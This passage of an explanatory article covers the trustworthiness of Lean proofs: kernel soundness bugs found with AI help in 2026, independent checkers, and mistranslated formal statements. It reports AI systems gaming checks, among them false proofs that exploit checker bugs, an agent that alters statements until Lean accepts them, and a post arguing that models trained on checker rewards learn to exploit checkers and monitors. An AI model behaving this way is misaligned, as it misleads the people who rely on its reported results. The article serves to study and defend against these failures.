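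The theorem applies to Lean as well. A proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something that Lean can't prove, and then the same question arises about that assumption. A proof inside Lean wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because a contradictory system can prove anything, including its own consistency. So a consistency proof for Lean can show only that Lean is consistent if some other system is.

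Benjamin Werner had worked in the opposite direction in 1997, constructing models of set theory inside a type theory like Lean's. Together, the two results show that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with these cardinals is. Lean's logical strength doesn't come only from the axiom of choice. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a similar type theory without choice needs only the extra rule that every statement is either true or false to prove the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

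Consistency also doesn't guarantee that what a system proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", because a contradiction in the enlarged system would give a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's theorem forbids. But the added axiom is then false, and the enlarged system proves it in one line. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) use this example in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* to ask whether a mathematician who believes in ZFC with the extra cardinals should also believe a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Knowing that Lean is consistent isn't enough to answer that.

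They show that Lean and this set theory prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, provided each statement is translated as users of the two systems would expect. The result covers the twin prime conjecture, Goldbach's conjecture, and the Riemann Hypothesis, which has an equivalent form about whole numbers. It does not cover some other statements, such as those about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers.

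The foundations are probably the safest part of a Lean proof. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and one would affect most published mathematics, not only proofs in Lean. When an AI-generated theorem turns out to be wrong, a bad definition or an added axiom is a much more likely cause.

### Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light

Other proof assistants give the same kind of guarantee. Rocq is the closest to Lean, with a similar type theory and a kernel that checks proof terms. Its command `Print Assumptions` lists axioms, and `Admitted` marks an unfinished proof. Rocq starts without Lean's three axioms, so users who want to reason with choice have to add an axiom for it. HOL Light and most work in Isabelle use higher-order logic, which is simpler and assumes less than ZFC. These systems also have small kernels. In them, a theorem is a protected kind of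 data that only the kernel's functions can create, and each function applies one rule of logic. A tactic has to call these functions at every step, so a faulty tactic can fail but can't create a false theorem. However, these systems don't normally build a proof term, so an independent checker has nothing to recheck unless the system also records the steps.

Some proofs can be translated from one proof assistant to another. Isabelle supports several logics, and an existing translator turns proofs in its higher-order logic into proofs in set theory. Bresolin and Mamino say that their result makes a similar translator possible for Lean proofs about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Someone would first have to formalize Carneiro's work in Isabelle, and they leave open whether the translator would be practical.

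## Errors in the checker and how independent checkers reduce them

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in its kernel, and AI models helped find at least three of them. Each of those three could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, and therefore of any open conjecture.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even, and triple it and add 1 when it's odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

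On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove a conjecture that is still open. The file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. But the proof worked only because of a bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, the same day. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes at length from the postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

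The bug was in the code for *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The type is nested if its members can contain a list of other members, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller trees, one for each child. Lean's kernel handles a nested type by temporarily turning it into several simpler types (ammkrn, *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*). In July, this step could drop part of a definition before the kernel had checked it, so the kernel could accept a wrongly typed expression.

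Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the version that accepted Kumar's file was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected, so a single file got past both checkers. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them.

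De Moura describes the Lean bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. A mathematician was unlikely to trigger it by accident, because Lean's normal front end would have caught the wrongly typed expression. Triggering it required code that sent a definition straight to the kernel.

### Other soundness bugs of 2026

A week before the Collatz report, Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug added little risk.

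The notes for version 4.33.1 from Lean (2026) list more faults. One could make the kernel incorrectly determine whether an expression was a statement. Another, in a cache, could make the result of checking whether two expressions matched depend on the kernel's earlier comparisons. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the cache fault using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different false proofs from it.

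The same release fixed two problems in software that the kernel relies on. Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs, had a fault that could corrupt memory, which an attacker could have used to prove `False`. Older versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, could give wrong results in rare cases.

Lean isn't the only proof assistant with such bugs. In March 2026 researchers working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

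In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited a fault in Lean's compiled code. The kernel wasn't at fault this time. The theorem's axiom report listed an extra axiom from `native_decide` (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

### From a rebuild to a verified checker

A reader can add defences one at a time. Each removes some ways for a bad proof to pass, but the reader must still trust other things.

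| Defence | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the project from source | Shows that the published text really produces a proof | All the code in the project, because building runs it |
| Replay the stored proof through the kernel | Catches theorems that a tactic added without a kernel check | The stored files, the computer that built them, and the kernel |
| Export the proof to an inert file | Lets a separate program check the proof without running the author's code | The exporter and the kernel |
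| Compare the theorem with a separately written statement | Catches a proof of the wrong theorem, changed definitions and added axioms | The reader's own statement, the comparison tool, the sandbox and the kernel |
| Check with kernels in other languages | Catches bad proofs that exploit a bug in only one kernel | That no proof can fool all the kernels at once |
| Use a checker that is itself proved correct | Rules out the kinds of bug that the correctness proof covers | The definition of "correct", the compiler, and whatever checked the correctness proof |

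Lean's tool for replaying proofs, lean4checker, reads the files that Lean stored during the build and sends their contents through the kernel again. It doesn't check whether those files contain the theorem the reader cares about. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) describes a case in which a proof by one of DeepSeek's models appeared to pass although Lean had never recorded the theorem. A replay wouldn't have caught this. Rute also shows that a file can change the meaning of "+" and then prove what looks like 1 + 0 = 0. Lean accepts the proof because the theorem is true under the new meaning, and both the replay and the axiom report look normal.

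Rute proposed a tool that would compare a submitted proof with a statement the reader had written. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, later built comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for high-risk cases. According to Lean's *Comparator*, it works as follows:

1. It builds the reader's statement file and the submitted proof, each in a sandbox.
2. It exports the results of both builds.
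3. It checks that the theorem is the same in both, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the reader has allowed.
5. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the reader chooses, through nanoda as well.

If the reader allows only the three standard axioms, comparator rejects the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the fourth step. But its result is reliable only if the reader's statement file and everything it imports are trustworthy. It also depends on the reader not having already built the submitted proof on the same computer, because malicious code could have altered the statement file.

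Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and comparator can't check whether that definition is useful. Suppose the challenge is to replace "answer" with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann Hypothesis holds exactly when "answer" does. A solver could define "answer" as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this solution, so according to its documentation, such challenges need another check, possibly by a person.

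The July bugs show that exporting a proof guards against some bugs but not others. Hulin's bug needed malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was safe from it. The Collatz bug was in the proof's definitions, which stay the same when the proof is exported. Lean (2026) warns in its notes for version 4.32.2 that someone could exploit this bug even when a reader used comparator. Later Lean release notes explain that bugs of this kind affect comparator unless the reader also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

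Running another kernel on a large project used to be slow. When Rute made his proposal in May 2025, Bailey replied that replaying everything suited high-profile results but was too slow for an AI training loop. It is now much faster. According to late November 2026 estimates from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers for Lean, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest entry, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds.

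### Checkers that come with a correctness proof

Lean4lean is a checker written in Lean by Mario Carneiro, who also proved the 2019 consistency result for Lean's logic. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) formally proves that parts of the kernel are correct, and the work has already exposed a soundness bug. But the proof doesn't cover inductive types. Lean4lean copied its treatment of them from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug as well.

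Two newer verified checkers are con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. In the Arena's tests, each rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined to judge the other three. They also declined six of the 150 valid proofs. Declining is inconvenient but safe, since a reader who gets no verdict can use another checker.

How far a verified checker can be trusted depends on exactly what its developers proved. A proof that a checker follows Lean's rules would rule out mistakes like the one behind the Collatz bug, but it wouldn't show that the rules are consistent. A proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler, the runtime or the part of the program that prints the verdict, which was the weak point in the SAT checker that Philipp altered. Some other kernel also has to check the correctness proof, so a reader may want to run that proof through several kernels too.

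### When errors in separate checkers are independent

Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for running several kernels, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This argument works well for accidental errors. If a faulty tactic happens to produce a bad proof that one kernel accepts, a kernel with different bugs would accept the same proof only by a further coincidence.

Using independent checkers works less well against someone who is looking for bugs, because an attacker can find a different bug in each checker and combine them in one proof. The Collatz file did this with one bug in Lean's kernel and another in nanoda. This is still much harder than fooling a single kernel, and whether it works depends on the versions the reader runs. A reader with the current version of nanoda would have been safe.

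Sometimes two checkers do share a bug. The August bug in recognizing statements, which version 4.33.1 fixed, was also in nanoda, which accepted the same false proof although Bailey had written it separately and in another language. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean didn't have this bug. The Collatz bug in July was in lean4lean but not in nanoda. Running the official kernel with only one of these two checkers would therefore have missed one of the bugs, but running it with current versions of both would have caught both bugs.

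A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much a shared bug matters. Suppose each checker has a 20% chance of a bug of its own that an attacker can find, and there is also a 2% chance of a bug that all of them share. If the attacker can always combine separate bugs into one proof, the chance of fooling three checkers is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2³ = 0.028, or about 2.8%.

The error rate is 21.6% with one checker. Going from one to three lowers it a great deal, but six would still leave it at 2.0%, because adding checkers doesn't remove the bug they share. At that point it is better to look for a checker with a different design.

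The Arena's results show that separate checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Nine of its 36 entries wrongly accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, and there were 29 wrong acceptances in total. That is an average of about 0.3 per invalid proof, but six entries accepted the same one, which tests a rule for nested types. Some of the six are probably variants of each other, judging by names such as metalean-slow and metalean-fast, but at least three seem to be separate projects. Nested types are complicated, and different programmers can easily get the same thing wrong.

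One reason checkers can share errors is that one may be a copy of another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a fork of nanoda. A developer who starts from scratch avoids this problem, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* states that kiota is not a nanoda fork. Kiota also recalculates some information instead of taking it from the exported file, which protects it from certain false entries there.

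Con-leche and con-ron may also share a design, although they are written in different programming languages. The Arena includes 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject, and the two gave the same result on all of them. The official kernel's results differed from theirs on several. Agreement between con-leche and con-ron is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct than agreement between either of them and nanoda.

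Different checkers can also rely on the same underlying software. The memory fault in Lean's runtime didn't affect nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime, but checkers written in Lean normally use it. Similarly, only a checker that does large-number arithmetic without GMP could have caught a wrong result from GMP.

AI systems have begun to write checkers too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote one in a new language called Vow. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as sound by construction on what it accepts, yet it accepted two invalid proofs in the Arena's tests. If the same model writes several checkers, they may share an error because the model misunderstood the same rule each time, even if they are written in different languages.

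Disagreements are still useful when the checkers aren't fully independent. In a June talk, Lean (2026) argued that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. If one accepts a proof and the other rejects it, at least one of them is wrong or doesn't support something in the proof, and the developers know where to look.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz case on his blog, Machine Logic, in a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a question about Lean's design. He says he isn't gloating, since Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, but he thinks there are lessons in the case.

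When a user defines an inductive type in Isabelle's higher-order logic, a program outside the kernel constructs it from simpler parts and proves the properties it should have. The kernel checks those proofs like any others, so if a bug in that program produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as it would one from a faulty tactic. Lean's kernel does the corresponding work itself, so a bug in that code can produce a false theorem.

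The bugs of 2026 support this argument, since the Collatz bug was in this part of the kernel. When Lean's kernel creates an inductive type, it also generates the rules for reasoning about the type's members. It began checking these rules a second time only in August, with version 4.33.1. The false proofs based on the cache fault also relied on a mismatch in such rules.

Lean's kernel can calculate directly with inductive types, which is why `rfl` can prove that 2 + 3 = 5. If a program outside the kernel built every type from simpler parts, the kernel would have more to check, and some equations that it now accepts by calculation might need their own proofs. We would also still need other checkers, because small kernels can have bugs too. But those checkers would be easier to write and would have fewer complicated rules to get wrong.

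### Do these bugs make machine checking less trustworthy?

These bugs are worrying because they were in Lean's kernel while people were relying on it, and nobody knows how many remain. The AI models that write proofs are also good at finding bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if developers reward models in training for proofs that pass a checker, the models will learn to exploit any weakness in it. A model trained to get past both the kernel and its monitors could probably fool many people too. The post announces a wager that within a year someone will publish a false AI-generated Lean proof that survives scrutiny.

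The DeepSeek case is some evidence for this. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, a developer called GasStationManager argued that the model had probably learned to reuse the trick that got its bad proof accepted.

Gopinathan reported the bug behind the false Collatz proof three days after Kumar published the file, and the fix took an hour. Mathematicians can take years to find a mistake in a written proof, and correcting it doesn't prevent the same mistake in other papers, whereas a kernel fix applies to every proof the kernel checks afterwards. Developers can also turn a false proof into a permanent test for every checker. An earlier page on the Arena listed 49 invalid proofs in its tests, and by late November there were 97.

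Formal proofs can also be rechecked later. If someone finds a kernel bug years later, others can run the old proofs through the corrected kernel to see whether any depended on the bug. In the November tests, the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accepted Mathlib after these fixes, which is good evidence that the theorems in that version never depended on the bugs.

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary formal mathematics is about as trustworthy as before, since these bugs were hard to trigger by accident. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs call for more caution than before, especially if only one kernel has checked them. The models may have found many bugs in a short time because they are working through a backlog of existing bugs, in which case discoveries should become rarer even as the models improve. If new soundness bugs keep appearing at the same rate, there will be more reason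 to worry. In the meantime, anyone who relies on an important theorem should recheck it with current versions of several kernels whenever one of them gets a soundness fix.

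## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

A kernel receives only a formal statement and a proof term, not the sentence in the paper or the newspaper headline, so it can't check whether the formal statement is *faithful*, meaning that it says the same thing as the text it translates. Running more kernels doesn't help, because they all receive the same formal statement. Comparator checks a theorem against a statement that the reader wrote, but the reader can mistranslate the claim too. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls comparing the formal statement with the original claim the crucial part of verification that people still have to do.

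### Six ways to misstate a theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily a translation can go wrong. His two-line Lean definition is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition because it is a well-formed statement. Klowden and Tao use the same example and point out that an AI system that made this mistake could produce a formally certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

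A translation can also leave out a hypothesis. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a nonempty closed interval has a largest value. Authors often omit "nonempty" because they take it for granted that an interval contains points. In Lean, though, the interval from 2 to 1 is a valid expression for the empty set. A function on the empty set has no values, so the theorem is false in Lean unless the interval is assumed to be nonempty.

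The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters as well. A sequence is bounded above if there exists a number C such that every term is at most C. Swapping the two gives "for every term, there exists a number C such that the term is at most C". This is true of any sequence, even an unbounded one such as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because C can be the term itself. A model could therefore prove the swapped version in one line, even for a sequence that is hard to prove bounded above.

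If the hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Suppose a theorem begins "for every even prime greater than 2". There is no such number, so any conclusion follows. The contradiction is obvious here, but a research theorem can have many technical conditions, and discovering that nothing satisfies all of them may take work.

Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers. As a result, x = 0 satisfies 1/x = 0 in Lean, although the equation has no real solution in ordinary mathematics. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a subtler example. A textbook defines a number as the least n for which a certain equation has no solution,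 but the equation has a solution for every n, so the number doesn't exist. Lean's function for the least element of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function compiles, and Lean accepts theorems about the number even though the textbook's definition doesn't give one.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every such equation, whether the number n exists. They conclude that no AI translator can be faithful in all cases. But no mathematician has a general method for these equations either, and a translator doesn't always need one, because it can add the condition "if such an n exists" to the theorem and leave the question open.

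The last kind of mistake is a wrong definition, like the one that made "prime" mean "odd". A number is *perfect* if its divisors, apart from the number itself, add up to it, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have asked for centuries whether an odd number can be perfect. Suppose the definition in a Lean file leaves out "apart from the number itself". For any n greater than 1, the sum then includes both 1 and n, so it is at least n + 1 and can't equal n. The theorem "no odd number greater than 1 is perfect" now has a two-line proof, although its wording hasn't changed.

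Unless the goal is to disprove the statement, a formalization mistake that makes it false is usually noticed, because every attempt at a proof fails and someone eventually asks why. Mistakes that make the statement easier to prove are more dangerous because the proof succeeds. An AI system that keeps revising a file until Lean accepts it is also more likely to end up with an easier statement than a harder one.

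### How many definitions a reader has to check

Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is two lines long, and a mathematician who knows Lean can find the mistake in a minute. All the other terms in the statement come from Mathlib. Many research theorems use concepts that Mathlib doesn't have yet, so someone has to define them first, and a reader has to check those definitions too.

Just stating a conjecture formally can take a lot of work. By November 2026, someone had proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, for Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. According to Xena, the statement alone depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

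The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem is that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. A reader can ignore most of them, because a proof can't change what a statement means. But around 5,600 lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which aren't in Mathlib. Buzzard writes that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

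Buzzard counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but falls short of the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper alongside a Lean file will probably assume that it does. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the release's written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

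### Meta's 26 textbooks

In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Lean users soon objected, and Bastounis and colleagues quote several of them. Meta's paper claimed that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single formalization without a fatal error, so he put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, where Meta claimed about 60%. He reported that the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib and had failed on everything else.

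McCarthy complained that the formal statements were wrong, while Nugent complained that the system had added nothing new, even if its statements were right. Their complaints concern only two of the 26 books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. But Lean had accepted all 45,000 declarations, including those McCarthy objected to, so that total is little evidence of how much of the books the system had translated correctly.

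Meta's project checked whether the translations were faithful as well as whether they compiled, but other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness.

### Is the Navier–Stokes theorem the Clay problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Institute's prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution with a Lean formalization. People still disagree about whether it answers the question.

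The official problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

| Statement | Setting | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | Space that repeats periodically | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Infinite space | A smooth force is allowed | The flow can break down |
| D | Space that repeats periodically | A smooth force is allowed | The flow can break down |

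OpenAI claims C and D. In its solution the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a shrinking vortex spins faster and faster until it becomes singular.

One issue is whether the Lean files really state C and D. If the formal statement omitted the condition that the force be smooth, the theorem would be much easier to prove. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found singularities with forces that weren't smooth, and Quanta Magazine reports that this is why their work fell short of the prize problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) noted in September that independent reviewers were still comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), by researchers working on related theorems, describes the files as proving forced breakdown in both settings,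 which matches C and D. By mid-October Avigad and colleagues, all seven of them experts in formalization, thought there was little doubt that the solution was correct. Even Bastounis and colleagues, who found intermediate lemmas in the Lean proof that don't match the paper, accept that Lean has established the final theorem.

The other issue is whether C is the question mathematicians had in mind. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts write the problem without a force, because they assumed a force didn't affect whether a singularity could form. The new method depends entirely on the force, and it isn't clear that anyone can extend it to a fluid without one. Some mathematicians may therefore say that OpenAI found a loophole. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he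 was "thrilled that the problem was solved". His description had included the option of a smooth force since 2000, so the option wasn't added to fit the proof.

Both sides can be right, because C doesn't contradict A. A fluid left alone may always stay smooth even if a carefully designed force can make it break down. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) describes statements A and B as still open. If the proof holds up, it is therefore fair to say that OpenAI's result solves the Clay problem as officially written, but not that it shows the equations break down on their own. Lean can't settle the disagreement, because it is about which question should be called "the Navier–Stokes problem". OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

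Other Lean projects on these equations also need careful reading. *The Positive Defect Problem* comes with verified Lean theorems about a possible route to settling statement B, but it states that its library contains no Navier–Stokes object. The theorems are about ordinary sequences and functions of time, and their link to fluids is assumed in the hypotheses. Another formalization, by Uda, proves that solutions of the unforced equations exist for all time in three dimensions. These are presumably the generalized solutions that Jean Leray found in 1934, which don't have to be smooth, so the result wouldn't establish statement A.

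### Tests for faithfulness

The most direct test is for an expert to read the formal statement and every definition beneath it. This works well for short statements, but experts don't always agree. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had three people review Lean translations of textbook statements, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. One translation omitted the statement that a map preserves multiplication, because Mathlib builds that property into the map's type. Only one of the three reviewers accepted this.

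The source text can also be wrong. Of the 227 textbook statements in the study, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context when the researchers extracted them. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so an expert may have to decide whether to translate what the author wrote or what the author meant.

Another way to test a formal statement is to derive known consequences from it. Anyone who doubts the faulty definition of "perfect" can try to prove in Lean that 6 is perfect. The proof fails because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 is 12. Putting zeros into Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem exposes the mistake immediately, and looking for an object that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses can reveal that the theorem applies to nothing.

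Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, built this test into an AI system called Theo. Before Theo formalizes a paper's main theorem, it defines any concepts that Mathlib lacks. It then states several well-known facts about each concept and tries to prove them from the new definition. If a proof fails, the definition may be wrong or only awkward to use, and Theo can try another in either case. Because the model might change a fact that it can't prove, a separate tool restores the original wording before Lean checks the proof.

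A third test is to write a second version independently and prove that the two are equivalent. For example, a number is also perfect if *all* its divisors, including the number itself, add up to twice the number. If Lean accepts a proof that the two definitions agree for every positive whole number, one can be wrong only if the other is wrong in the same way. Two versions written by the same model could still share a misunderstanding.

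Proving equivalence works better as a test for definitions than for whole theorems. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, because each can be proved without assuming the other. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a model that should translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "there are infinitely many prime numbers." Both are theorems, so Lean would accept a proof that they are equivalent. A useful test must therefore restrict the proof. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, required each proof to use the statement it started from.

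Translating the Lean code back into prose lets someone compare two texts in the same language. In Theo, one model sees only the Lean code and describes it in English, and the system compares this description with the original statement. A tool first removes comments from the code, because the model could learn the intended meaning from a comment such as "this is Fermat's Last Theorem". Names can also mislead the model, which may see `IsPerfect` and write "n is a perfect number" without noticing that the definition is wrong. The translation back into English also needs checking, since it can introduce new errors or accidentally correct errors made in the translation into Lean.

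Finally, a model can compare the formal statement directly with the text. This test takes the least effort and is already common in research. For example, *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted audits compared its formal statements with the manuscript, and that no outside person has reviewed the formal development. Such an audit is a model's assertion about a formal proof. If it is wrong, the proof may still be valid but establish a different theorem from the one in the text.

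### How accurate the automatic tests are

Zhang and colleagues took their 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis, and had eight AI systems translate them into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and both model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For every system, more translations compiled than passed, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

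The most capable of the eight, an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and see Lean's error messages, had the largest gap. It produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 passed the faithfulness test. Three people reviewed the 67 that failed, and a majority found real errors of meaning in 54, more than a quarter of the statements that Lean had accepted. The error messages helped the agent most in getting its code to compile, but changing a rejected statement's meaning can be an easy way to make Lean accept it, and nearly half of that improvement consisted of statements that failed the faithfulness test.

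People also checked some of the translations that the judges had passed. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 from the agent, and three reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 from a different system, Harmonic's Aristotle. Both rates are about 96%, but they depend partly on how many translations were faithful to begin with. Of Aristotle's 53 translations that compiled, 47 were faithful, so accepting all 53 would have been right 89% of the time. The judges passed two of the six that had the wrong meaning.

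The table gives the two error rates separately. In the first three rows, the rates cover only translations that compiled and are calculated from the published counts. The first row is an estimate because people checked only a sample of the accepted translations.

| Test | Translations tested | Unfaithful ones caught | Faithful ones wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges (Zhang and colleagues) | The agent's | about 54 of 60 (90%) | about 13 of 138 (9%) |
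| Two model judges (Zhang and colleagues) | Aristotle's | 4 of 6 | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| LeanScorer, an earlier automatic judge (Zhang and colleagues) | Aristotle's | 3 of 6 | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Derived consequences (Mohammad and Sheikh) | DriftBench | 89.6% | 3.0% |

The last row comes from *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026). Its benchmark, DriftBench, has 2,183 pairs of a mathematical statement and a Lean translation, with labels for known kinds of error such as a swapped quantifier or a dropped hypothesis. The paper's test generates statements that should follow from the claim and others that should imply it, then tries to prove the same relationships for the Lean translation. On DriftBench, a model judge caught 63.3% of the errors, and checking only whether the code compiled caught 41.2%.

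The test has to check both what follows from the claim and what implies it. Suppose the claim is "every multiple of 4 is even". A translation that is too strong, such as "every number is even", still implies everything the claim implies, so checking consequences won't expose it. Checking statements that imply the claim can, because some of them may not imply the translation. That second check misses a translation that is too weak, such as "every multiple of 8 is even", but the claim's consequences can expose it if some of them don't follow from the translation.

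A consequence is no use if Lean can easily prove it on its own. "12 is even" follows from the claim about multiples of 4, but Lean can prove it without either version of the claim. Mohammad and Sheikh limit each proof attempt to 30 seconds, which prevents many of these independent proofs when the consequence is hard, but about 7% of attempts that should succeed also run out of time. The test can't detect a difference in convention if every consequence it tries comes out the same under either convention. A model also translates the consequences into Lean, and a mistake in that translation can affect the result.

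Equivalence proofs are reliable when they succeed, but they often fail. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted translations, each pair from the same statement, where an expert had confirmed one translation in each pair. An automatic prover showed that 113 of the pairs were equivalent. The other 70 remained undecided and may still be equivalent, because the prover's search was limited. It succeeded with only 67 of the 137 pairs that were worded differently.

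Newer models make far fewer translation errors. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, each working in a single attempt, compared with 21% of its own. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled, but a later review found real errors in only four. A judge weaker than the translator will mostly raise false alarms, much as an answer matcher's rejections become less reliable when the model gets more answers right. However, the reviewers were also models, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own work. The review covered only the rejected translations, so it couldn't find errors that GPT-5.2 had missed.

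These are textbook statements, and Mathlib already defines most of the concepts in them. The results don't measure how often the same models would make mistakes with 5,600 lines of new definitions.

### When a hard proof supports its own definitions

A proof can be evidence that the definitions it uses are right. Euclid proved that 2ᵖ⁻¹ × (2ᵖ − 1) is perfect whenever 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, which gives 6 for p = 2 and 28 for p = 3. This theorem is false under the faulty definition of "perfect", so if Lean accepts a proof of it, the file can't contain that mistake.

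Buzzard argues on Xena that by far the strongest evidence for the correctness of Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If one definition were slightly wrong and described some other group instead of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The list includes 26 sporadic groups and several infinite families, so there are many definitions in which a small error would have made the proof impossible.

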